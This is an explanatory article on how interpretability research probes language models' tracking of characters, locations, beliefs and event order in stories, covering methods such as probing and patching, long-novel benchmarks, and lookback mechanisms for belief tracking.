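# How language models keep track of characters, events and time in long stories: what interpretability shows

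## What is narrative state, and how can one look for it inside a language model?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next piece of a text. Given a story, it can often correctly answer questions about where a character is, what another character knows, and which of two events came first. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations behind such answers. Ordinary testing compares a model's inputs with its outputs. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, mechanistic interpretability examines the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, called activations, and the learned weights that produce them.

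Narrative state is what is true in a story at a given point: where people and things are, who knows what, and what has happened. Stories make good test material because their facts are new. A model can't have learned from its training text where an invented character left an invented letter, so unless it makes a lucky guess, it has to get the correct answer from the story. In *Are NLP Models Good at Tracing Thoughts*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) surveyed the datasets for narrative understanding and found that most hold stories of only a few sentences. Most experiments that interfere with a model's internals also use texts of about that length, so their findings may not hold for book-length stories.

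### A letter in four sentences

A very small story already contains most of the difficulties:

> Anna put a letter in the desk. She left the house. Ben moved the letter to his coat. He had written it a week earlier.

| After the sentence | Where the letter is | Who has it | Where Anna believes it is | Place of the event in story order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna put a letter in the desk. | desk | nobody | desk | second |
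| She left the house. | desk | nobody | desk | third |
| Ben moved the letter to his coat. | coat | Ben | desk | fourth |
| He had written it a week earlier. | coat | Ben | desk | first |

The letter's location and possession both change in the third sentence, but they are different facts. If Ben had moved the letter to a drawer, its location would have changed but nobody would be carrying it. Anna's belief about where the letter is does not change, because she has gone. From the third sentence on, a reader has to keep track of both where the letter is and where Anna thinks it is. Psychologists have tested children with such false-belief stories since the early 1980s. In the best-known early version, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells, a boy named Maxi believes his chocolate is still in the blue cupboard after someone has moved it to the green one in his absence. Stories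 like this have become the standard test of whether language models can reason about beliefs, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026).

The fourth sentence is a flashback. Text order is the order in which a text presents events (put, left, moved, wrote), and story order is the order in which they happen in the story (wrote, put, left, moved). The flashback doesn't change where the letter is, so a reader who took the latest sentence as the current state of the story would be mistaken. But it does change what the earlier sentences mean, because the reader now knows that Ben pocketed a letter he wrote himself and will start to wonder why.

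### The reader's side: situation models

Psychologists call what a reader builds from such a text a situation model. Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch introduced the idea in 1983, describing it as the "cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" that a text is about (quoted in Gernsbacher). They distinguished it from the reader's memory of the text itself.

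A 1972 experiment, described in Zwaan and Radvansky's (1998) review *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, shows the difference between remembering a sentence's wording and remembering the scene it describes. Some participants heard that three turtles rested on a log while a fish swam beneath them. Many of them later wrongly recognised a sentence in which the fish swam beneath "it", the log. Participants who heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely made this mistake, although the wording changed in the same way. The participants had remembered the scene, and the altered sentence describes the same scene only when the turtles are on the log, because a fish beneath them is then also beneath the log.

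In 1995, Zwaan and two colleagues proposed in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* that situation models have five dimensions along which readers connect events in memory: time, space, causality, intentionality (the characters' goals) and protagonist. The letter story involves all five, though readers have to infer the goals and causes. Researchers have begun to look for the same dimensions in language models. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) reports a search for time, space, causality and character in an older model's representations of fiction.

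In Zwaan and Radvansky's account, the reader builds a current model from each clause and then links it to an integrated model of everything so far. They call this step updating. At "She left the house", the reader connects "she" to Anna, assumes that the leaving follows the putting, and links the new event to the integrated model. The assumption about time is an example of what linguists call the iconicity assumption, which is that events happened in the order the text presents them unless something signals otherwise. In the flashback, "had written" and "a week earlier" are the signals. When texts departed from chronological order, readers in the experiments that Zwaan and Radvansky review answered fewer questions correctly, recalled the order of events less well and took longer to process the text.

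Human readers, however, are an imperfect standard. The same review found strong evidence that readers keep track of time without being asked to, but no strong evidence, as of 1998, that they do the same for space.

Zwaan and Radvansky also distinguish a situation model from a schema, which is a person's general knowledge of a type of situation. A schema covers how restaurant visits usually go, while a situation model represents one particular lunch. The distinction matters for language models too, because a model might answer "desk" only because it has learned that letters in stories are often in desks, without having tracked this letter.

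### What a transformer stores as it processes a story

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The letter story comes to about thirty. Each token begins as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the vector h after layer ℓ is

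h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Because the components' contributions are added together, a researcher can calculate what any one component contributed and subtract it. Much interpretability research depends on this property.

Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head derives a query, a key and a value from every token, all of them vectors shorter than the residual stream. The head compares the current token's query q with the key k of each token up to that point by computing the score q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's residual stream. Suppose the story continues with "The letter is now in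 Ben's". If a head at "Ben's" has a query that matches the key at "coat", it copies information from "coat" to "Ben's", where the model must predict the next word.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so nothing in the fourth sentence can alter the vectors at the first. A model can therefore compute each token's keys and values once and store them in the key-value cache, where later tokens can attend to them. When Ben moves the letter, the model cannot correct what it stored at "desk". The outdated location stays in the cache beside the new one, and the mechanism that produces the answer has to favour the right one.

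The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the obvious obstacles to following a narrative that spans several novels. A single novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of many current models.

### Five ways of looking inside

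Probing tests whether a property can be read off an activation. A researcher writes many variants of the letter story, in which the letter ends up in a coat, a bag or a drawer, records the vector h at the final full stop of each, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the place from h. A linear probe computes only Wh + b, which gives a score for each candidate place. If it does well on variants it was not trained on, the location is decodable at that token and layer. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) applies this method after every sentence of short simulated stories in which, for example, Mary carries some milk to the garden and leaves it there. A probe can also succeed without detecting where the letter is. If only the coat stories contain the word "coat", the probe may have learned only which places the text mentions. Better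 variants mention all three places every time and change only which object goes where. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and measuring how much better the real probe does.

Patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different text. Take a twin of the letter story in which Ben moves the letter to his bag, and follow both versions with the question where the letter is. Then run the original again, but overwrite the vector at "coat", in one layer, with the vector that the twin produced at "bag". If the answer switches to "bag", the model was relying on what that token holds at that layer. A common measure of the effect is

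recovery = (M(patched) − M(original)) / (M(twin) − M(original))

where M is the strength of the model's preference for "bag" over "coat". A value near 1 means that this single replacement reproduces the twin's answer; near 0, it did nothing. Repeating the patch layer by layer shows up to which point the information still has to come from "coat", and from which point other tokens have already picked it up. With a different twin, in which Anna stays and watches, patching can also separate belief from fact: one looks for a vector that changes the answer to "Where will Anna look?" and leaves the answer to "Where is the letter?" alone. What patching does not settle is the form of the information. A vector may matter because it holds the place itself, or because it holds something that leads to the place.

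Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. If the model without one head still reports correctly where Anna put the letter but no longer where Ben moved it, that head is necessary for dealing with the move. An unchanged answer would be weaker evidence that the head plays no part, because transformers are redundant and other heads may supply the same information. Necessary components may also not explain the whole behaviour. Components are sufficient only if they reproduce the behaviour when the researcher replaces everything else with activations from another run. Barez and colleagues estimate that the components researchers identify typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour.

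Steering adds a vector v to an activation h, scaled by a chosen strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. One way to obtain v is to take the difference between the average activation over stories in which Anna sees the move and the average over stories in which she does not. If adding v makes the model answer that Anna will look in the coat, that direction influences answers about her belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar experiment with two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on false-belief stories, which are usually a few sentences long. Probes on the attention heads could decode separately what the protagonist believed and what was true. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions then changed the models' performance, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. This is evidence that the directions influence the models' answers, but weaker evidence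 of how the models ordinarily reach them, because an added vector can disturb several things at once or produce an activation that no real story would.

A sparse autoencoder needs no question in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation h as a sum of a few features out of many thousands: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the features and z, which is mostly zeros, holds their strengths. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of z,

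‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

and researchers then label each feature by the texts that activate it most. On the letter story this might bring up features for concealment, for departures, or for the past perfect of "had written". A feature for "Anna's letter is in Ben's coat" is much less likely, because the autoencoder learns its features from a large body of text in which that combination never occurs.

In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues searched three models of up to eight billion parameters for features that become more active the more story-like a text is. They used passages with a median length of 104 words. Some of the features had apt labels, such as "sentences containing significant chronological or sequential events". Many were about grammar, and one of the closest matches, with a correlation of 0.86, was a feature for punctuation and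 sentence endings. Removing the features damaged the models' predictions of narrative passages more than of other passages, while removing equal numbers of random features did not have this effect. But the features capture what stories have in common, which makes them more like a schema than a situation model. Finding out how a model represents the location of one letter in a story requires probes and patches made for that question.

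### Decodable is not the same as used

The most important caution in this field is that information can be present in an activation without affecting the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap using single factual statements. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge whether each statement was true or false, but instructed it to answer wrongly. They then used a sparse autoencoder to rank features by how closely they aligned with a probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about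 6 percent, and removing the same number at random flipped 1 percent.

A model can also use information that probes mostly miss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the image that showed the objects changed the model's answer, though probes recovered little of the count there. In the final layer, probes could decode the count well from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

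The letter story allows both errors. A probe may find the coat in the vector at the final full stop even though the model retrieves the answer from the word "coat" and does not use the full stop. Or a probe may find nothing at a token that the answer depends on, because the token holds only a pointer to the information or because a linear probe is too simple to read it. Probes take little compute and are good at suggesting where to look, but showing that a model uses a piece of narrative state requires an intervention that changes the answer as predicted.

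### Running state or retrieval on demand

A transformer could arrive at "in Ben's coat" in two broad ways. Under the running-state hypothesis, it updates a summary of the story as it reads, so the letter's location is ready for use by the final full stop. Under retrieval on demand, it leaves each fact at the token where it came up and combines facts only when a question calls for them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this contrast precise for texts of a few sentences about objects in seven boxes. If the model builds up a state as it reads, some fixed-length representation, such as the residual stream of the last token, should encode the contents of every box, whichever box the question is about. Otherwise, only the contents of the box in question should appear, and only after the question has identified that box.

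Applied to the letter, the hypotheses make different predictions about one place: the full stop after "earlier", before anyone has asked anything.

If the model keeps a running state, probes at or near that full stop should be able to recover the whole right-hand side of the table above: the letter is in the coat, Ben is carrying it, Anna believes it is in the desk, and the writing came before everything else. This should hold even though the last sentence is about something that happened a week before. The model should also use this state to answer later questions. If the vectors at the full stop are replaced, in every layer, with those from the twin story with the bag, the model should tend to answer "bag" when later asked about the letter.

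If the model retrieves information on demand, its activations at the full stop should hold little beyond the sentence that just ended. A probe there might still detect that the text has mentioned a desk and a coat, but not which of them contains the letter. Patching should change the answer at "coat" but not at the full stop. The letter's location should become decodable only at the tokens of the question.

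A probe can do poorly at the end of a story even if the model still holds the information at an earlier token. De Langis and colleagues tested probes on 25 pairs of short stories, identical except that in one version a sentence contradicts something earlier, as when Mary the vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. At the end of the contradictory sentence, the probes told the two versions apart with about 80 percent accuracy. At the end of the story, accuracy was lower, and for the smaller models it fell to between 50 and 60 percent, which is close to guessing. The researchers suggest that the information may fade as the text goes on, or that it may stay at the token where it arose, where attention can still reach it, without being passed forward. A third possibility is that a summary exists at some other token, such as the last mention of a character.

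A model might also combine a running record with retrieval on demand. It might keep track of who is present, which helps to predict almost any next sentence, and look up where a letter is only when the letter matters. In Zwaan and Radvansky's account, human readers also combine the two. They keep the integrated model in long-term memory, while working memory holds the current clause and cues for retrieving the relevant parts of the rest. Tang and colleagues' work with boxes suggests that transformers retrieve on demand, at least in texts of a few sentences.

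In a text this short, a model can get the right answer either by keeping a running state or by retrieving facts when it needs them. Both would be harder in a novel. A running state would have to fit hundreds of facts into vectors whose size does not grow with the book. Retrieval would have to pick the right token from a hundred thousand or more, including those for all of the letter's earlier locations.

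## How well do current models follow a long story?

Even very long novels now fit into the largest context windows. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares the lengths of well-known books with the windows of recent models.

| Book | Approximate tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 (200,000) | Gemma 4 31B (256,000) | GPT-5.6 Sol (1,050,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 64,000 | fits | fits | fits |
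| *Great Expectations* | 245,000 | too long | fits | fits |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | 640,000 | too long | too long | fits |
| *War and Peace* | 753,000 | too long | too long | fits |

*Great Expectations* barely fits in Gemma's context window, leaving about 11,000 tokens for the question and answer. A model may not be able to use everything in its window, and test results depend a good deal on the task.

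### Whole novels compared with single chapters

Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, tested seven models from early 2025 on forty English novels, ten in each of four length groups. Each model had to summarise the novel in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

Annotating forty novels by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers compared each model with itself. The model first did the same tasks on every chapter separately. Chapters averaged about 3,700 tokens, a length that models handle easily. The researchers then merged the chapter answers: they joined the summaries, kept each character's latest location and added up the time. A score from 0 to 1 shows how closely the model's answer for the whole novel agrees with this merged answer. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent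 of the models that could take in the longest novels:

| Task | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000–64,000 | 64,000–128,000 | Over 128,000 | Randomly paired answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Locations | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Elapsed time | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

GPT-4.1's summaries remained good at every length, but it scored poorly on locations even for short novels and worst for the longest ones. Llama 4 Scout, which has a context window of ten million tokens, scored only 0.02 on locations in the longest group. Some models also did worse at summarizing longer novels. Gemma 3's summary score fell from 0.72 on the shortest novels to 0.16 on those between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens.

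These scores measure consistency, however, and the chapter answers may themselves be wrong. If three years pass between two chapters, the sum of the chapter times can be three years too short, however well the model read the whole book. A worse problem with the time task is that models did about equally well when they received only the title and author. With the same input, summary scores fell by only about a third, but location scores fell to nearly zero. The location task is therefore the best evidence here of what models take from the text itself, and it is also the task on which they did worst.

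### A test of writing, not reading

Mann, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *NarrativeWorldBench*, report that 21 models run into a ceiling on narrative structure and decline steeply over long distances. Their material is serialised audio drama, with episodes of about 4,800 words. The main measure concerns plot beats, which are standard turning points such as "catalyst" or "all is lost". It combines precision P, the share of the beats in a model's episode that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct beats that the episode contains:

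F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The leading models all scored between 0.78 and 0.81 at a distance of 50 episodes. GPT-5's score fell from 0.93 at 10 episodes to 0.73 at 200.

Each model receives the start of a series and a scene plan for a much later episode, and then writes that episode without having read the ones in between. At a distance of 200, 199 episodes are missing. The decline therefore shows how hard it is to continue a story across a growing gap, not how much a model forgets, and the results reveal little about how well a model follows a story it has read. The decline may also partly reflect a change of material, because the median series runs to 178 episodes and at least half are too short for a test at 200. The ceiling applies only to the distance of 50, since the same models score above 0.9 at 10. Most of the researchers work at the audio company Pocket FM, and the paper also presents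 their own model, which scores at least 0.84 at every distance.

### Questions about whole novels

A more direct test is to give a model the whole book and ask about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska et al., 2024) introduced NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of claims about recently published novels. One claim in each pair is true and the other is false. A model gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so guessing earns about 25 percent. One pair is about whether a character in *The Tainted Cup* can work out what kind of portal a key opens. She cannot, and a reader can explain why only by knowing that the "key" is really a cure for poisoning. In 2024, the best of ten models, GPT-4o, got 55.8 percent of the pairs right, and no open-weight model (one that anyone can download) beat chance.

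Open-weight models now do far better on comparable tests. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on 4,708 questions from four tests about whole books. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with a window of a million tokens, received the full text and answered 74.3 percent correctly, with scores from 71.9 to 76.6 percent on the four tests. GPT-5.5 answered 56.7 percent correctly, but with a window of 232,000 tokens and on no more than 100 questions per test. It is also older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its score is a poor guide to what closed models can do now.

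One of the four tests, *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026), has 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels of up to a million tokens. In the researchers' own evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, answered 79.6 percent correctly and did about as well on the longest books as on the shortest. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse as the books got longer. A perfect score may not be possible, because the researchers checked 100 of the questions and answers by hand and found errors in five.

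According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark*, o3 scored 100 percent in 2025 on somewhat shorter stories, at 128,000 tokens on the Fiction.LiveBench test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6 percent. Epoch AI says that the test has only 36 questions about 30 stories, each cut to several lengths, and that the answers require understanding characters' minds and the order of events.

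Two older conclusions no longer hold: that open-weight models are stuck near chance on whole novels, and that accuracy has to fall once a book passes 64,000 tokens. The poor results on locations are harder to dismiss, because a model could do well on typical questions about a novel and still do badly on the location task. A typical question requires one fact or one chain of facts, while the location task requires knowing where every character is at once.

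### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did worse when that document was in the middle of the stack than when it was near the beginning or end. This became known as the "lost in the middle" effect.

In a test of this kind, the position of the relevant text now makes little difference for large models in English. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 20 documents and moved the relevant one through five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, or 10 to 14 answers out of 500. The smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, had a gap of 6.8 points. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was still 6.2 points.

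Models can still do much worse on material in the middle of a long text when the surrounding text resembles it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem among up to 64,000 tokens of other material. When that material consisted of other problems with their solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent of the target problems at the end of the text but only 8 percent in the middle, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score dropped by only 4 points. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, the scores of all four newer models in the study dropped by between 16 and 56 points. The five older models often seem to have answered the wrong problem. When the target was in the middle, 76 percent of their wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end.

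*MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also found that accuracy was lowest in the middle of the text when the answer was a word or a paragraph. But when the task was to fill in a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle.

A novel may be closer to the mathematics experiment than to a stack of unrelated documents. If Anna writes twenty letters in a book, a model asked about one of them has to distinguish it from the other nineteen.

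### Finding, combining and noticing a change

Suppose the letter story is spread over a whole novel. Anna puts the letter in the desk in chapter 2, Ben moves it to his coat in chapter 20, and someone asks about it after chapter 40. A model could go wrong because it doesn't find a passage, doesn't combine the passages it finds, or misses that one fact has replaced another.

Models can easily find a passage when the question uses similar words. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) gives a model a novel and a piece of literary criticism with a quotation from the novel removed, and asks it to supply the quotation. This is harder because the critic's argument may share few words with the passage that supports it. Open-weight models did much worse than the best closed ones.

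A model may be able to find each relevant passage but still fail to combine them. On NoCha, Karpinska and colleagues found that models did much better on pairs of claims that a single sentence could settle than on pairs that required reasoning over the whole book. Finding a contradiction also requires comparing passages. A story with n passages has n(n−1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so a story ten times as long has roughly a hundred times as many. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used language models to list contradictions in machine-written stories. The number reported per 10,000 words fell by about 40 percent between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about as much again between 50,000 and 100,000. Wan and Chen attribute this to the models missing more contradictions, not to better writing.

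The clearest example of a missed change comes from a log of updates, not a story. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports tests of Jev, a model that chooses between given options in a single pass. In logs of up to 20,000 tokens, Jev found every individual update when asked about it. When asked for a user's current state, it became less accurate as soon as there were two updates, and with sixteen its accuracy was between 53 and 80 percent. Of 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier state of the same user. This is like answering "desk" while being able to report that Ben moved the letter to his coat. The comparison is inexact because the user's state depended on all the updates together, so some of these errors may come from failing to combine the updates.

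Tests that check for outdated answers are becoming more common. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) describes StateMemBench, which checks for them in dialogues. The location task of Hamilton and colleagues comes close to doing this for novels, but its similarity score does not distinguish a location that used to be correct from one that never was. Asking separately where Anna put the letter, where Ben put it, and where it is now would reveal more. If a model gets the first two right but answers "desk" to the third, it has found both passages but missed the change.

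### Why a correct answer is not enough

A model may answer questions about a novel correctly because it already knows the book. Du and colleagues began with 11,584 generated questions and kept about a tenth, discarding most of the rest because at least one of four models could answer them without seeing the novel. Using recently published books reduces this problem, but a model can still be right for the wrong reason. On NoCha, models often gave inaccurate explanations even when they labelled a claim correctly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that when ChatGPT tracked changing states step by step, it sometimes got a state wrong and then switched back to the correct one at a step that did not mention that state. A test of only the final state would count this as a success.

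Even when a model does get the answer from the text, it can do so in very different ways. *MEMENTO* also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to search a book and take notes as it went. With no more than 20,000 tokens in view at a time, it answered 67.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 74.3 percent for GLM-5.3 with the full text. Belcak and colleagues likewise found that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a range of long tasks when they worked with short contexts and regularly condensed what they had done so far. We can read the small model's notes, but we can't tell from GLM-5.3's score whether it kept track of the story as it read or looked up details when asked. Hamilton and colleagues suggest using mechanistic interpretability to find out how models keep track of narrative state and whether they represent it the way people do.

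## How does a model keep characters, their possessions and their beliefs apart?

To answer who has a letter in a story, a model first has to connect the letter with the right person. Researchers call this binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) illustrates it with the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie." If a model stored only that the text mentions Pete, Ann, jam and pie, it couldn't answer who loves pie, because "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" mentions the same people and foods.

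Tokens can't attend to later ones, so when "Ann" comes before "pie", the vector at "pie" can include information about Ann, but not the other way round. Models therefore tend to collect the information about a group at its last member, here "pie".

### From binding IDs to ordering IDs

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed the first detailed explanation in 2023, according to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026). In their account, the model tags Ann and pie with the same internal label, which they called a binding ID, and tags Pete and jam with another. When asked about pie, the model uses the label they share to find Ann. In 2024, Qin Dai and colleagues found that these labels follow the order of the text, with one label for the first group, another for the second, and so on. They called the labels ordering IDs and located them in a few directions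 in the residual stream.

Also in 2024, Nikhil Prakash and four colleagues looked for the components that use this information. They found a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task, in which a small number of attention heads track an entity's position and fetch what belongs to it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, sharpens this positional mechanism. Both 2024 studies used lists of about seven groups, and at that length position alone predicted the models' behaviour rather poorly.

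### Lookbacks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the whole process in very short stories. Its dataset, CausalToM, consists of stories in which two characters each fill a container. In a typical story, three sentences and 34 words long, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The instructions tell the model that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw, and that it should answer "unknown" for everything else. Bob therefore believes the bottle contains beer and has no belief about the cup.

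Prakash and colleagues explain the model's answers with a mechanism they call a lookback. It works like a cloakroom where the attendant writes the same number on two tags, pins one to the coat and gives the other to the guest. The tag on the coat is the address, the guest's tag is the pointer, and the coat is the payload. In a transformer, an earlier token's vector holds both the address and the payload, and a later token's vector holds the pointer. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the query and key match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

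Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, a model with 80 layers, the process has four steps:

1. The model assigns ordering IDs. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer and coffee are the first and second drinks. The IDs of characters and objects are in the vectors of their own tokens at layers 20 to 34.
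2. Copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup reach the token "coffee", where they form an address. The payload beside them is the ordering ID of coffee, "second drink". This information is at "coffee" at layers 33 to 38.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and copies of their IDs move to the final token, the colon after "Answer". There they form a pointer, which matches the address at "coffee" and brings back "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
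4. "Second drink" now becomes a pointer itself. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word. This is the answer lookback, and it takes place between layers 52 and 56.

The model mostly retrieves information on demand, but it does some preparation. "Coffee" comes before the question, so the model has to attach the address without knowing what the question will be. It finds the relevant drink only once the question has named a character and an object. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours this arrangement because a model can't answer in advance every question that might follow a text.

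### An answer that is wrong in both stories

The best evidence for the pointer comes from patching the final colon. In the original story, Bob's bottle comes first and contains beer, Carla's cup comes second and contains coffee, and the question is about Carla's cup. A twin story puts Carla and her cup first and changes both drinks, so that the answer to the same question is tea. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at the colon with the one from the twin, one layer at a time. The model's new answer shows what the vector contained:

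| What the vector at the colon contains | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer yet | coffee, as before |
| A pointer to the first drink | beer, the first drink in the original story |
| The answer itself | tea, as in the twin story |

The researchers ran this test on 80 pairs of stories. Patching at layers 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to beer, which is correct in neither story. This strongly suggests that the vector contained the drink's place in the list but not the drink itself. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to tea in all 80 pairs, so by then the model had fetched the word.

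Another experiment tested the address. This time the twin story had the same characters, containers and drinks, but the two sentences about them were in reverse order. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at "beer" with the vector at "beer" from the twin, and did the same for "coffee". This changed the ordering IDs but not the words. At layers 33 to 38, the model's answer switched to the other drink, as expected if the pointer now matched the address at the wrong token.

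The same experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But these two and the original model were the only three of fifteen that got more than 80 percent of the CausalToM questions right both with and without information about who could see whom. Gemma-3-27B, for example, got 53 and 39 percent. The findings therefore describe only models that can reliably answer questions about these stories, and the other models may do something else.

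### Who saw what

In some of the stories, a further sentence says that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob then knows what is in the cup, and the model should answer "coffee" instead of "unknown". Prakash and colleagues found evidence of a third lookback here. They propose that the model creates a visibility ID at the new sentence. One copy stays there as an address, and another moves to the question as a pointer. To test this, they took a story in which Bob cannot see Carla and patched in vectors from a twin in which he can:

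| Tokens patched | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about visibility | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | after 31 |
| Both | 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, patching either place alone had no effect, but patching both changed the answer. A lookback would produce this pattern, because replacing only the address or only the pointer leaves two labels that don't match. The researchers think the payload contains Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model retrieve the facts about Carla when asked about Bob, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to determine whether this is right.

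Characters in CausalToM either know what a container holds or don't know, so none of them has a false belief. To study false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used BigToM, an existing set of short stories in which something changes and a character may or may not notice. Patching the sentence that says whether the character noticed changed the answer up to layer 17, patching the question changed it after layer 26, and patching both changed it throughout. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because they could not repeat all their experiments on BigToM. They also found that the pointer occupies different directions in the residual stream in the two datasets, so directions found in restaurant stories may not help locate the same pointer in a novel.

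If this account is right, a model can answer questions about false beliefs without keeping a separate picture of the world for each character. In the story of Anna's letter, the key-value cache still contains a representation of the desk after Ben moves the letter. The model only has to select a different stored location for "Where will Anna look?" than for "Where is the letter?"

### Outdated beliefs, photographs and Python

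Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how this selection depends on the question. In one 70-word story, approximately, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching version, Alice sees Bob move it. The researchers patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B separately. One group of heads, mainly in layers 29 to 35, influenced the answer based on whether Alice's belief was out of date. Another group, mainly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the location.

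The same middle-layer heads were active in tasks that had nothing to do with minds. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to say where the truck is in the picture. In another, a line of Python code either copies a list, so the copy keeps its old values when the original changes, or gives the same list a second name. The effects of individual heads in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph stories and at 0.87 with their effects in the code. Sahin and colleagues then took the average change in these heads between up-to-date and outdated photographs and added it to the heads during belief stories. This pushed the model towards the other location slightly more strongly than the corresponding change from the belief stories did.

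These heads seem to detect that a record is out of date, whether it is a belief, a photograph or a variable. In people, by contrast, a region near the back of the brain's right side responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though researchers dispute how specialised it is. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal in the model selects the old or the current value, and that a lookback then fetches that value. When they removed the signal from stories with a false belief, the retrieval heads attended more to the truck's current location than to the old one. But each story has only two locations and one move, so it is hard to distinguish a pointer from a general bias towards the location mentioned first.

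Some stories state what a character believes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* examined pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Here the model needs no lookback to work out what Anna saw. When a character's belief depended on what she had seen, changing which person she had watched paint the cup changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99 percent of cases.

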